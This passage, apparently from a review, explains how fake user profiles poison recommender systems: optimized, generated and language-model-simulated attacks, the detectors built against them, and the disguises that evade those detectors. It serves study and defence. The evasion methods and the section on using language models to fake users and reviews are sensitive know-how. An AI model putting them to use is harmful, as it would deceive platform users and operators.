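where I is the identity matrix and the sum covers everyone who has rated the item, including the fake users. The inverse works like a division, so a fake rating has less effect on an item with many raters. Suppose that every user vector is just the number 1 and λ is negligible. The item's number is then the average of its ratings. Raising one fake rating by a point moves the prediction by a sixth of a point if five honest users have rated the item, and by 1/2,001 of a point if 2,000 have.

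The shortcut holds the real users' vectors fixed. In actual training, Alice's vector would shift in response to the items' vectors, which would then shift again.

### Making the fake ratings look ordinary

Li and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, its settings and all the ratings. They defend this as a worst case, on the principle that a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its method secret. Their attacker can promote or demote an item, make recommendations worse overall, or combine goals, for example by promoting one item while disturbing the other predictions as little as possible.

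The simpler version of their attack picks each fake user's items at random and optimizes only the ratings. A second version adds a disguise by drawing fake profiles with a probability proportional to

exp(−Σ (f(i) − m(i))² / 2s(i)² + β · gain)

where m(i) and s(i) are the mean and standard deviation of the real ratings of item i, and the gain is whatever the attacker wants to maximize. The first term favours ordinary ratings and the second favours harmful ones, with β setting the balance between them. To draw such profiles, the method adds a little random noise at every gradient step.

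The researchers tested both versions on a MovieLens set with 20 million ratings by 138,000 users. The undisguised attack damaged the system's accuracy most, but a statistical test distinguished its choice of films from that of real users. With β at 0.6, the disguised attack did slightly less damage, and the test found no difference (p was about 0.7). However, the researchers had chosen 0.6 partly because the p-value settled there, so the test is not independent evidence that the disguise works.

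Both versions outperformed fake users who chose films and ratings uniformly at random. This is a weak baseline, because even the random template uses ratings that follow the site's overall distribution. It remained unclear whether optimization could beat a good template.

### Choosing which items to rate

The next attacks optimize the choice of filler items. They draw each filler's rating from a bell curve around that item's average, as the average attack does, so any advantage over the average attack comes from the choice of items.

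Fang and colleagues (2018) attacked graph-based recommenders, which link each user to every item they have rated. To find films for Alice, the system simulates a walker who starts at Alice, follows a random link to a film she has rated, then another to someone else who rated it, and so on. The walker is more likely to follow links with higher ratings, and at each step may jump back to Alice. The system recommends the films the walker visits most, excluding those Alice has already rated.

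A fake profile helps the attack if walkers reach it and then move on to the target. If four honest users and one fake user have given a filler film the same rating, a fifth of the walkers leaving that film go to the fake user. With 499 honest users, the share falls to one in 500, although many more walkers pass through a film that popular. Unlike a template, the optimizer can account for these effects across the whole graph. Each extra filler also gives walkers another way to leave the fake profile without reaching the target, which may be why longer profiles did worse on MovieLens 100K.

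An optimized 1% attack with ten fillers per profile, computed with full knowledge of the system, raised the hit ratio of randomly chosen films on MovieLens 100K from 0.22% to 0.69% for lists of ten. The best template raised it to 0.30%. The optimized attack therefore reached six or seven of the 943 users and the template reached three, compared with two before any attack. On Amazon Instant Video, which has 5,073 users and much sparser data, the optimized attack raised the hit ratio from 0.19% to 6.25%, and the average template raised it to 3.97%.

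The paper's most striking figure is that a 1% attack made an unpopular item reach about 580 times as many users. Most of that increase comes from the item's low starting point, 0.01% of users. The average template also raised its reach more than 300 times, to 3.23%.

Fang, Gong and Liu (2020) next attacked matrix factorization in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*. Li and colleagues had tried to change predictions across the whole rating table, while this attack aims to get the target into top-ten lists and concentrates on certain users. An influence function estimates, without retraining the system, how much the predictions for the target would change if it lost one user's ratings. The attacker picks the 400 most influential users and designs the fake profiles around their lists.

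The table gives hit ratios for ten-item recommendation lists on Amazon Digital Music, which has 8,844 users. The attacker knew everything about the system. The first two attacks are from Li and colleagues.

| Attack | 0.3% fake profiles | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.17% | 0.17% | 0.17% |
| Optimized ratings, random fillers | 1.07% | 18.03% | 57.02% |
| Optimized and disguised | 1.38% | 19.85% | 57.31% |
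| Aimed at all users' lists | 4.98% | 24.92% | 58.32% |
| Aimed at 400 random users' lists | 1.41% | 20.54% | 56.53% |
| Aimed at 400 influential users' lists | 5.43% | 25.67% | 60.21% |

Most of the improvement over Li and colleagues comes from targeting recommendation lists. Selecting influential users adds a little more, though on Yelp, the other data set, it did slightly worse than using all users at an attack size of 0.5%. The advantage shrinks as the attack grows. With 27 fake accounts (0.3%), the new attack reached about four times as many users as the better of the two older attacks, but with 442 accounts (5%) it reached only 5% more.

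The study has no template baseline, so the table can't show how much optimization adds to a good template. Even the attack with random fillers reached 57% of users, which suggests that on sparse data like this, most of the effect comes from the number of accounts.

Neural networks make the inner problem take much more computation, because a gradient search might need thousands of training runs. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Huang, Mu and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by starting from the result the attacker wants. The method trains a copy of the recommender normally, then trains it further with a reward for recommending the target, until it resembles a successfully attacked system. Training makes predictions match ratings, so the items that this altered copy predicts a fake user will like suggest which ratings would have produced such a system. Those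 items become the fillers. The method favours items that earlier fake profiles haven't used, so that the target becomes linked to a wide range of items.

The recommender combined matrix factorization with a neural network and used only whether someone had rated an item, not the number of stars. At an attack size of 5% on MovieLens 100K, the optimized attack raised the hit ratio of random target films from 0.25% to 1.51%, compared with 0.81% for the best template. For films with fewer than six ratings, it raised the hit ratio from zero to 2.06%, compared with 0.25% for the best template. The gap was much smaller on a music data set from Last.fm, where the optimized attack reached 2.43% for random artists and the random template reached 2.16%.

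In another test, fake profiles no longer had to rate the target. The optimized attack still raised the hit ratio on MovieLens 100K to 0.64%, while the templates had almost no effect. The comparison isn't quite even, because the optimizer could still choose to include the target, whereas a template would include it only by chance. But the result suggests that some accounts in an optimized attack might never need to rate the item they promote.

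*Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (2019) extends the approach to older, nearest-neighbour systems by formulating attacks on them as optimization problems.

### Training a network to invent users

According to the review *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024), optimized attacks often focused on doing harm and neglected concealment (Li and colleagues' disguise is an exception), which led researchers to generative adversarial networks. Such a system trains two neural networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into fake profiles, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Ideally, training continues until the discriminator can do no better than guess.

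Christakopoulou and Banerjee (2018), in *Adversarial Recommendation*, used a network designed for images to generate 64 fake users, treating each user's MovieLens 100K ratings as an image of 29 by 58 pixels. They then adjusted the fake users' ratings to serve the attacker's goal. To do this, they changed the ratings slightly in several directions, refitted the recommender each time, and measured the attacker's loss, rather than calculating a gradient through the training. The attacker therefore needed to know the model and how the operator fitted it, and had to refit it many times.

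The attack was very good at narrow goals. It removed the top recommendation from a user's top ten for 53 of 55 users. Lowering a film's average predicted rating among everyone who hadn't rated it was much harder. The attack achieved the intended one-point drop for only 6 of 29 films, and for another 6 the average stayed the same or rose.

The researchers found that targeting the person with the highest predicted rating for a film was a better way to demote it. For *The Joy Luck Club*, this lowered the predictions for the five most promising viewers by 8 points on average and raised those for the five least promising by almost 6. Ratings run only from 0 to 5, with 0 meaning unrated, so much of this movement fell outside the scale.

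Their evidence that the fake users looked real is less convincing. One measure compares the real and fake users' ratings film by film, counting "not rated" as a value, and the average difference stayed close to zero on a scale from 0 to 1. But about 94% of the MovieLens 100K table is blank, so fake users who had rated nothing would score only about 0.06. They also compared broader patterns of correlation between films, a harder test, and found them similar before the attack-specific adjustments.

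A later method, from *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (2022), trains a generator to produce fake profiles from a sample of real ones, because profiles invented from scratch may lack the patterns of real users. It is designed for an attacker who doesn't know the details of the recommender, but the attacker still needs some users' full rating histories, as in the much older attack that copied profiles from the database. A program can collect these histories from sites that publish each user's ratings or reviews.

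### Practising on a substitute model

An attacker who doesn't know the real recommender can optimize fake profiles against a substitute and hope they also work on the real one. Tang and colleagues criticized earlier studies because most had tested their attacks on the same model they had optimized against. They also argued that the gradients in those studies were wrong because they completely ignored the effect of the fake ratings on the trained parameters. This second criticism is too strong for the study by Li and colleagues, whose formula lets the item vectors change with the fake ratings, although it holds the real users' vectors fixed.

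Calculating the exact gradient means working back from the finished model through every parameter adjustment made in training to the fake ratings. This requires a saved copy of the parameters for every step, and both memory and extra computing time grow in proportion to the number of steps. Tang and colleagues therefore also tried working back through only the last few steps.

On an artificial data set with 900 real users, 100 fake ones and 300 items, the exact gradient gave the target a hit ratio of 0.568. Computing the gradient through only the last 5% of the steps gave 0.368, about two-thirds as high. Recommendations of other items were about as accurate as before, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would probably not have noticed the attack.

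The more realistic test used check-ins at 14,000 venues by 13,100 users of Gowalla, a location-sharing service. The researchers optimized 131 fake users (1%) against a matrix factorization model, then tested the same fake users on six recommenders, including that model. They promoted five venues at once and counted a hit if any of the five appeared in a user's top 50 recommendations.

| Recommender | Popular venues, before | Popular venues, after | Unpopular venues, before | Unpopular venues, after |
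|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization (the substitute itself) | 10.1% | 14.1% | 0.05% | 1.8% |
| Item-based nearest neighbours | 15.0% | 25.5% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Variational autoencoder (a neural network) | 9.6% | 16.8% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 11.8% | 12.5% | 0.2% | 1.8% |

The table shows four of the six systems. The attack transferred to all of them, and for popular venues it affected the item-based system more than the model it was designed for. It had little effect on popular venues in neural collaborative filtering, the type of system that Huang and colleagues attacked.

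Tang and colleagues conclude that unpopular items are harder to promote, while Fang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues report larger gains for them. The disagreement is mostly about whether to measure gains in percentage points or relative to the starting value. In the matrix factorization model, the hit ratio rose by 4 percentage points for popular venues and by less than 2 for unpopular ones, but the unpopular venues' hit ratio grew more than 30-fold. A seller who needs a certain number of customers should care about the percentage points.

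More accurate gradients did not always make the attack transfer better to the real recommender. Backpropagating through a tenth of the training steps usually worked much better than the older approximation when the substitute was matrix factorization, but it mostly brought no improvement when the substitute was a neural network. Fake profiles that fit the substitute very closely may be exploiting features that the real recommender doesn't share.

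### Using a language model to play the user

The attacks described so far use the site's own data to model real users. A language model has already learned a lot about films and the people who watch them, so it can imitate a horror fan without any ratings from the site. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) applies this idea to attackers who know little about the system.

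If an attack uses only ratings, a language model may add little to the attacker's knowledge. It can name bestsellers and the favourites of a particular audience, but public lists already provide those. It could make the fake profiles more coherent, because it can simulate a person whose ratings reflect a consistent taste, whereas a template uses random fillers.

The simulated users' reviews are probably the bigger change. Some recommenders use review text, so fake reviews give the attacker another way to influence them, and customers read the reviews either way. Writing a different, believable review for every item in a few hundred profiles used to take a lot of paid labour. Language models make this cheap, so they may matter more for lowering the cost of each fake account than for making each one more powerful.

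### What optimization gains when the attacker knows less

Fang and colleagues (2018) and Huang and colleagues provide the best evidence. Both tested their own attacks alongside template attacks, then withheld information from the attacker. The table gives hit ratios in top-ten recommendation lists for randomly chosen targets, all at an attack size of 5%.

| Recommender and data | What the attacker didn't know | No attack | Best template | Optimized |
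|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-based, MovieLens 100K | Nothing | 0.22% | 0.52% | 1.68% |
| Graph-based, Amazon Instant Video | Nothing | 0.19% | 27.75% | 29.66% |
| Neural, MovieLens 1M | Nothing | 0.17% | 0.80% | 0.99% |
| Neural, MovieLens 1M | 70% of the ratings | 0.17% | 0.69% | 0.92% |
| Neural, MovieLens 100K | The number of layers | 0.23% | 0.92% | 1.50% |
| Neural, Last.fm | The number of layers | 0.09% | 1.89% | 2.14% |
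| Matrix factorization, MovieLens 100K | The algorithm | 1.04% | 1.98% | 2.26% |
| Matrix factorization, Amazon Instant Video | The algorithm | 0.01% | 58.95% | 58.52% |

Losing 70% of the ratings hardly weakened the optimized attack. But Huang and colleagues' test with an unknown network was mild, because the attacker had all the data and knew the type of model, and only the number of layers differed.

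In the last two rows, the attacker optimized the profiles for a graph-based recommender but the operator used matrix factorization, and most of the optimized attack's advantage over the templates disappeared. At an attack size of 1%, the best template reached 1.25% of users on MovieLens and the optimized attack reached 1.24%. On Amazon Instant Video, they reached 41.5% and 41.6%. The average Amazon video had only four or five ratings, while a 1% attack gives the target about 50 top ratings. With that many, it made almost no difference which other items the fake users had rated.

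The templates in these comparisons may also have been weaker than necessary. A bandwagon attack should include items that many people have rated, but on the star-rating data both groups instead chose items with high average ratings. Items with a perfect average usually have very few ratings, so a profile built from them would overlap with hardly anyone's. A properly built bandwagon attack might have closed some of the remaining gap.

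Tang and colleagues' results are more favourable to optimization. Their baseline, fake users who clicked on the targets and on random venues, worked against only some recommenders, while the attack optimized on matrix factorization transferred to all of them. Optimization may therefore help partly by making attacks more reliable. But their attacker had the complete data set, and the baseline was again a simple one.

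None of these comparisons with templates tests an attacker who lacks both the algorithm and a large part of the data, as most outsiders would. Fang, Gong and Liu came closest, by hiding some of the ratings and the length of the vectors. Their attack still outperformed the disguised attack of Li and colleagues, but the attacker knew that the system used matrix factorization and saw the ratings closest to the target first, which are probably the most useful. For an outsider who knows neither the model nor most of the data, the evidence gives little reason to expect optimization to do much better than a well-chosen template. Optimization is likely to matter most to a well-informed attacker with very few accounts, who can't make up for badly chosen items by adding more profiles.

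## Detecting fake profiles one at a time

An outsider does about as well with a good template as with an optimized profile, so most attackers will probably use templates. If Eve's software fills in fifty accounts by the same rule, each account will have some property that few real users share. A detector is a program that looks for such properties and flags suspicious accounts. The operator can then ignore those accounts' ratings, give them less weight, or have someone check the accounts. Most early detectors analyzed each account's ratings separately and used little information about what groups of accounts did together.

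### What gives a profile away

In *Preventing Shilling Attacks in Online Recommender Systems* (2005), Chirita, Nejdl and Zamfir proposed a measure called rating deviation from mean agreement, or RDMA:

RDMA(u) = (1/N(u)) Σ |r(u,i) − mean(i)| / NR(i)

Here N(u) is the number of ratings by user u, and NR(i) is the number of ratings item i has received from all users. Each rating adds its distance from the item's average, divided by NR(i). The same distance therefore counts for more on an obscure film than on a famous one.

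Suppose Alice has rated 50 films that have 200 ratings each, and each of her ratings is one star from the film's average. Her RDMA is 1/200, or 0.005. One of Eve's fake profiles rates 50 random filler films that have 25 ratings each, also one star from each average, plus the target film. The target had five honest ratings averaging 2.5, and nine fake five-star ratings have raised its average to 4.1. The fillers add 50 × 1/25 = 2 to the sum, and the target adds 0.9/14, or about 0.06. The profile's RDMA is therefore 2.06/51, or about 0.04, which is eight times Alice's.

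The target contributes only about 3% of that total, so the profile stands out because of its fillers. Most films in a catalogue have few ratings, so randomly chosen fillers are mostly obscure films, while real people mostly rate popular ones. A genuine fan of little-known documentaries would also get a high RDMA.

A variant, WDMA, divides by the square of NR(i). In the example, one of Eve's fillers then counts 64 times as much as one of Alice's films. Williams found this variant slightly more informative than RDMA against random, average and bandwagon attacks, and slightly less so against the segment attack.

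Another feature is a profile's average similarity to its nearest neighbours. A profile from an average attack is slightly similar to nearly all users and very similar to the other fake profiles, so its score is suspiciously high. But a long profile from a random attack correlates with hardly any real users, so its score is suspiciously low when averaged over a large share of the user base. Williams therefore used two versions of the feature, one averaged over 450 neighbours, about half of all users, and one that used only the two closest and discounted neighbours with few shared ratings.

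The simplest feature, length, measures how far a user's number of ratings is from the average. An unusually high number can suggest a fake profile, because a program can enter more ratings than a person is likely to enter by hand.

### Features made for one template

Williams found that these general features couldn't reliably separate fake profiles from eccentric real ones, especially when the profiles were short. So he and his colleagues added features that test whether a profile fits a particular template.

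To check for the average attack, the detector treats each item the profile rated 5 as the possible target in turn. It calculates the average squared difference between the profile's other ratings and those items' averages, then keeps the smallest result. If Eve gives every filler item its average rating, rounded to the nearest whole star, the result is about 0.08. A real user whose ratings typically differ from the average by one star gets about 1.

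For the random attack, the detector checks whether a profile's filler ratings correlate with the items' averages. Random ratings lack this correlation, which real people's ratings usually show. For the segment attack, the detector takes the average of the profile's top ratings and subtracts the average of the rest. A segment profile has only fives and ones, so the gap is 4, the largest possible on this scale.

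One last feature does use other accounts. The detector counts how many profiles have each item as their suspected target, and an account becomes more suspicious if many others seem to share its target.

Williams compared the features by information gain, which measures how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about whether a profile is fake. The tests used a 5% attack on MovieLens 100K. With 47 fake profiles among 990, the initial uncertainty is about 0.276 bits, so a feature with that much information gain separates real from fake profiles perfectly.

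| Feature | Random (push) | Average (push) | Segment | Love/hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile length | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.269 | 0.267 |
| RDMA | 0.240 | 0.229 | 0.239 | 0.249 |
| Similarity to 450 neighbours | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.180 | 0.155 |
| Distance of fillers from their averages | 0.099 | 0.093 | 0.222 | 0.200 |
| Gap between target and filler ratings | 0.130 | 0.189 | 0.276 | 0.276 |
| Shared suspected target | 0.194 | 0.185 | 0.176 | 0.267 |

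The rating gap identified segment and love/hate profiles perfectly, since hardly any real person uses only the two ends of the scale. The distance feature did worst against the average attack, which it was designed to detect. The fake ratings in these tests were drawn from a bell curve around each item's average, and that spread may have been enough to make them look like a real person's.

Profile length probably looks better here than it should. Each score is an average over eight filler sizes, from 3% to 100% of the catalogue. Even if length had been perfect at seven of them, it would have needed at least 0.2 at the eighth to average 0.267. So it must have worked well even at a filler size of 3%, which gives a fake profile about 50 ratings, an ordinary number on MovieLens. This is probably because all the fake profiles in a given test had the same length, so the feature could pick out that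 exact number. Eve could avoid this by varying the length of her profiles.

### Turning features into a verdict

Chirita, Nejdl and Zamfir combined their measures into a probability that a profile is fake. The recommender then multiplies the profile's similarity to every user by one minus that probability, so a suspicious profile is less likely to be chosen as a neighbour. They tested this on a fairly easy case, in which the fake profiles rated every film in the catalogue and promoted three films at once, all of which had few ratings and low average scores.

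Burke, Mobasher, Williams and Bhaumik used supervised classification, training a program on labelled examples to tell genuine profiles from fake ones. Williams's version used 15 features. For training data, he took half of the MovieLens ratings, assumed they all came from genuine users, and added fake profiles from 19 attacks with various templates and filler sizes. The fakes made up 10.5% of the training set. He then injected new attacks into the other half. The segment attack in the training data promoted films to Harrison Ford fans, while the one in the test data promoted films to horror fans, so the classifier couldn't detect it just by memorizing titles.

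He measured recall, the share of fake profiles that the detector catches, and specificity, the share of genuine profiles that it leaves alone. In 1% push attacks, recall was at least about 70% for every template and filler size. Random and bandwagon profiles were easy to catch even when short. Average and segment profiles were harder to catch when short and became easy as they got longer, since a longer profile gives the detector more ratings generated by the same rule. Short profiles in nuke attacks, which try to demote an item, were harder still, and recall for some 1% nuke attacks was not much above 50%.

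Attack size had opposite effects on different templates. For random, average and bandwagon attacks at a filler size of 3%, recall slowly fell as the attack grew, because a large attack changes the averages that the features depend on. If 90 fake profiles give an obscure film a 5, its average is close to 5, and a rating of 5 barely deviates from it. The segment attack was very hard to detect at an attack size of 0.5% but became much easier to detect as it grew, because its profiles are similar enough to form a distinct cluster. Love/hate profiles followed the same pattern as the segment attack.

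This is odd, given that the rating gap had identified segment profiles perfectly. Information gain measures how useful a feature can be, at best, against a known attack. The classifier had to use one set of examples for all templates, and it evidently didn't make the best use of the rating gap when there were few fakes. High scores for individual features are therefore a poor guide to what a working detector will catch.

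The damage an attack still does after detection matters more than the number of profiles the detector catches. Without a detector, a 5% attack raised predictions for the target by about 1.4 points. Chirita and colleagues' method cut the effect of small average attacks by half or more, even though it caught fewer of the profiles. Williams's classifier did better against random and average attacks, except the largest ones. It did worse than the older method against small segment attacks, which had as much effect on their audience as a 5% average attack. The classifier almost neutralized segment attacks of 3% or more, except very large ones.

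### Most of the flagged accounts may be real

Williams's classifier correctly classified between 97% and 99.5% of genuine profiles. But genuine profiles far outnumber fake ones on most sites, so even a classifier with a low false-alarm rate can flag more genuine profiles than fake ones.

Take a site with 10,000 accounts, of which 1% are fake. A detector with 95% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 95 of the 100 fake accounts and 495 of the 9,900 real ones. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are really fake, is 95/590, or 16%. In general, if a share s of accounts is fake,

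precision = s × recall / (s × recall + (1 − s) × false-alarm rate)

The table keeps recall at 95% and varies the other two numbers.

| False-alarm rate | Precision if 1% of accounts are fake | Precision if 0.1% are fake |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 2% |
| 3% | 24% | 3% |
| 1% | 49% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 49% |

Williams's earlier work with Burke and Mobasher had reported precision, but he switched to specificity because he wanted to know how many genuine users the detector would exclude. That's a good reason, but specificity doesn't depend on how rare fakes are, so it can be high even when most flagged profiles are genuine. On 943 real users, a false-alarm rate of 3% means 28 wrongly flagged people. A 1% attack has only nine fake profiles, so precision is at most 9/37, or about 24%, even if the detector catches all of them.

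Low precision is tolerable if the operator only ignores the flagged profiles' ratings, but not if it closes accounts or accuses sellers of fraud. Williams's system stopped using flagged profiles to make predictions for other people. Wrongly excluding 3% of real users increased the average prediction error from 0.7742 to 0.7772 of a star, which was not a statistically significant difference.

The average error may also hide harm to users with unusual tastes. A detector is more likely to wrongly flag these users, and recommenders are valuable partly because they can match them to one another. If the detector excludes most of the documentary fans, predictions for the few who remain could get much worse without changing the overall average much.

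Running a second test on the flagged accounts can improve precision. If that test also catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the real users, about 90 fake accounts and 25 real ones remain, and precision rises from 16% to 78%. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes, whereas RDMA and WDMA would both flag the same documentary fan. A better second test is whether the flagged accounts all favour the same item, because the 495 real users among them are unrelated and unlikely to share an obscure favourite. Williams points out that one profile may resemble an average attack by chance, but a thousand such profiles with the same target probably don't.

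### Finding fakes without examples

A supervised detector needs labelled examples of fake profiles. In *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering*, Mehta (2007) objected that existing detectors required a lot of training data and still had low precision. He proposed methods that use the structure of the ratings instead of labels.

The best known of these, PCA-VarSelect, uses principal component analysis, a technique that finds the few patterns accounting for most of the variation in a table of numbers. It works in five steps:

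1. Subtract each user's average from their ratings and divide by the spread of those ratings, so that harsh and generous raters become comparable. Unrated items count as zero.
2. For every pair of users, multiply their adjusted ratings item by item and add up the products. This gives a table of how strongly each user varies together with each other user.
3. Find the principal components of that table. Each component is a pattern of agreement, and every user has a weight on it.
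4. For each user, add up the squares of the weights on the first few components.
5. Sort the users by this total and flag the r users with the smallest totals.

In *PCA_Detector*, a software implementation of detection by principal component analysis, Myasuka describes the method as picking out the users with low covariance. The first principal components consist of tastes that real users share, and fake profiles with random filler ratings contribute little to them.

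As a simplified example, suppose 900 real users all correlate with one another at 0.2, while nine fake profiles correlate with one another at 0.9 and not at all with real users. The strength of a pattern shared by n users with correlation c is 1 + (n − 1)c, which gives 1 + 899 × 0.2 = 180.8 for the real users and 1 + 8 × 0.9 = 8.2 for the fakes. The first component is therefore the pattern of the real users. Each real user has a squared weight of 1/900 on it, and each fake has zero.

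Near-identical profiles expose themselves because they all get nearly the same score. They sit next to each other at the bottom of the list, and one cutoff removes the lot. (If the method also counted the second component, it would pick up the fakes' own pattern in this example. Real audiences have many patterns of taste, so a pattern that only nine accounts share would probably come much further down.)

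The example also shows two ways the method can fail. A real person who has nothing in common with anybody also gets a score of zero. And with 201 fake profiles, the strength of their pattern is 1 + 200 × 0.9 = 181, slightly greater than that of the real users. The first component then describes the fake profiles, and the method flags real people instead. Real data is messier, but an attacker with enough near-identical accounts can make the method treat real users as the outliers.

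Mehta reported high accuracy for his methods. *Unsupervised strategies for shilling detection and robust collaborative filtering* (Mehta and Nejdl, 2009) describes the principal-component detector and another that sorts users into overlapping groups and looks for a group whose members are unusually alike. Both detectors rely on fake profiles being similar to one another.

The method's high accuracy in such tests depends on choosing the right value for r, the number of accounts to flag. An experimenter who has injected 50 fake profiles can set r to 50, but a site's operator doesn't know whether there are 50, 500 or none. If r is 100 and there are 50 fakes, precision can't exceed 50%, and if nobody is attacking the site, all 100 flagged accounts are real. Later researchers have tried to remove the need to know r in advance, for example by adding noise to the ratings and running the analysis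 again.

### How attackers can hide

Researchers publish their detectors, so Eve can run one on her own profiles before submitting them. Williams tested three disguises that she might use:

- Noise injection adds a small random amount to each filler rating.
- User shifting raises or lowers the filler ratings of a profile by an amount that differs between profiles, which makes the fakes less alike.
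- Target shifting gives the target a 4 instead of a 5 in a push attack, or a 2 instead of a 1 in a nuke attack.

Target shifting made little difference to detection. The other two evaded detection much better, especially with short profiles. Recall fell by more than 37% for average push attacks, by more than 30% for average nuke attacks, and by more than 50% for random nuke attacks.

Without a detector in place, the noisy and shifted profiles moved predictions nearly as far as the originals did. Williams had hoped that disguises would reduce the effect more. He thought the standard templates were efficient because researchers had worked backwards from the recommendation algorithm to find them, so departing from them should weaken the attack. Eve would then need more accounts, and a large attack is easier to spot in other ways.

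Changing the recommender helped more than improving the detector. When Williams added the n/50 discount for users with few shared ratings, short profiles lost most of their influence, while the detector caught long ones. Together, the two defences limited the largest prediction shift from any of the attacks, disguised or not, to 0.06, compared with 0.86 for the basic recommender. Williams warned that the combination might do less well against attacks that concentrate on popular items.

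Cheng and Hurley challenged the assumption that fake profiles resemble one another by designing profiles with low similarity for use against recommenders that group users into clusters. According to an abstract in the privacy and security session of the 2009 ACM RecSys programme, these profiles remained effective and could easily avoid detection by principal components. They also argued that such recommenders had seemed robust only because nobody had yet designed attacks for their weaknesses. The same could be true of any detector with a good record against standard templates.

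### The average-over-popular attack

In *Statistical Attack Detection* (2009), Hurley, Cheng and Zhang studied a simple way to disguise the average attack. Eve still gives each filler its average rating, but she picks her fillers at random from only the most popular items, say the top 10%.

In MovieLens 100K, the top 10% of films is 168 films. Suppose these films have 40% of all the ratings. An average user, with 106 ratings, would have rated about 42 of them. A fake profile that rates 50 of the 168 has 12 or 13 films in common with her, compared with three if its 50 fillers come from the whole catalogue. Under the n/50 rule, the fake profile's similarity to her keeps about 25% of its value instead of 6%.

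The popular fillers have about 240 ratings each, so a one-star difference adds only 0.004 to RDMA, and Eve's profile scores about the same as Alice's. The profiles also match the tastes that make up the first principal components, because those tastes consist roughly of popular films at their average ratings. Eve therefore evades RDMA, the discount and PCA-VarSelect with a single change, and she needs to know only which films are popular and roughly how much people like them.

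This disguise also weakens Eve's attack. With a dozen shared films, her profile loses the extreme correlations that help short random profiles, so real neighbours may outrank it. A similar attack, the 2% average attack with the 100 most-rated films, reached only 3% of top-ten lists. That experiment had no version with random fillers, so we can't tell how much of the weakness came from choosing popular films.

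Hurley, Cheng and Zhang answered with a detector based on classical statistics. It compares how likely a profile would be under an attack with how likely it would be for a real user:

L(u) = P(profile of u | attack) / P(profile of u | genuine)

The detector flags the account if L(u) exceeds a threshold. If both probabilities are correct, then by a theorem of Neyman and Pearson, no other test with the same false-alarm rate catches more fakes.

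The choice of items alone can be strong evidence that a profile is fake. In an ordinary average attack with a filler size of 3%, every film has a 3% chance of being in the profile. If only 0.3% of real users have rated a film, finding it in a profile multiplies L by 10. If 40% of real users have rated another film, its absence multiplies L by 0.97/0.60, or about 1.6. Over 50 fillers and hundreds of omissions, these factors combine into overwhelming evidence.

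The average-over-popular attack avoids this test, but its profiles are unusual in another way because every film except the target is popular. If 40% of a real user's ratings go to popular films, the chance that all 50 of them do is 0.4 to the power of 50, or roughly 1 in 10^20. The real chance is higher, since people don't choose films independently and some newcomers rate only hits. Still, an operator who expects this attack can detect much of it.

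The operator has to know what the attack looks like to write down P(profile | attack), but Eve can change how it looks. If she picks each filler with a probability proportional to its popularity, as real users in effect do, her profile will contain a normal number of popular films. The operator can then look for another difference, for instance that real people's obscure films tend to be of the same kind. Each step makes Eve's task more complicated, but she usually acts after the operator and can see what the published detectors look for.

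### Detectors trained on invented attacks

The same problem affects every supervised detector. Researchers have lacked confirmed fake profiles from real recommenders to train on, so they generate their own. Seminario observes that detection research has relied on the same laboratory templates as the attack studies. A detector trained on these templates learns to recognize profiles generated by the researchers' own software.

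In a side experiment, Williams trained a decision tree to name the template behind each profile, or to label it authentic, and it was right 97.4% of the time on held-out parts of the training set. Most of its errors came from confusing bandwagon and random attacks, which differ only in a few bestsellers. This accuracy is impressive, but the test profiles came from the same generators as the training profiles. When he disguised the same templates with a little noise, which the classifier hadn't seen in training, recall dropped by a third or more.

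The genuine profiles in the training data have weaknesses too. Williams had to assume that MovieLens contained no fakes. If it did, the classifier learned to treat them as real, and any it caught would have been counted as false alarms. MovieLens 100K also leaves out casual visitors, who are a large part of the user base on many sites. New fake accounts look most like these visitors, so a false-alarm rate measured on MovieLens may not apply to casual visitors at all.

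Profiles from generative networks are harder to detect because they copy the patterns of real users instead of following a fixed rule. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2020) built fake profiles this way in *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* and reported that the profiles were "virtually undetectable" by a leading detector of the time. That result is for one detector, and a detector trained on such profiles might catch more of them, but the defender would have to obtain them first. Optimized profiles raise the same difficulty because the optimization can penalize profiles that look unusual.

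Some researchers have built detectors specifically for disguised attacks. Kapoor, Gupta and Kumar did so in *An Obfuscated Attack Detection Approach for Collaborative Recommender Systems* (2018) because earlier detectors worked less well on these attacks. This approach helps against the disguises in the training data, but that doesn't show how well it would work against new ones.

Detectors from 2024 and 2025 increasingly use neural networks. Some link users with similar ratings in a graph and learn from the links, while others train a network to combine the verdicts of several classifiers. These detectors can find patterns that researchers didn't define as features, but they still need examples of attacks, which researchers still mostly inject themselves. Their reported accuracy, the share of all accounts they classify correctly, can also mislead. If 1% of accounts are fake, a detector that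 never flags anyone is 99% accurate. In an attack that adds 20 fake accounts for every 100 real ones, the same detector is 83% accurate. Average accuracy across attack sizes is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector catches the small attacks that worry operators most.

A more demanding test would leave whole families of attack out of the training data and report recall and false alarms on those families alone. Williams's disguised profiles are a mild version of this test, since the underlying templates were in the training data, and detection still suffered badly. A profile from a language model that simulates a consistent movie fan would be much harder to detect. It might have no odd features of its own, so the operator would have to look for evidence in what it shares with other accounts, such as a target or the timing of its ratings.

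## Detecting coordinated groups on real platforms

A site's operator can compare accounts using records that aren't in the ratings table, such as when each account acted and which device or IP address it used. These records help expose Sybil accounts, which a single party controls and passes off as separate people.

Coincidence quickly becomes less likely as the number of items that accounts share grows. Suppose a site has a million users, and 0.1% of them rate each of five obscure films in a given week. If people choose films independently, the expected number who rate all five is 1,000,000 × 0.001⁵, or one billionth. If twenty accounts did it, they must have had something in common, which could be Eve's software or a festival that showed all five films. A group detector can rule out chance, but someone still has to find out whether the cause was dishonest.

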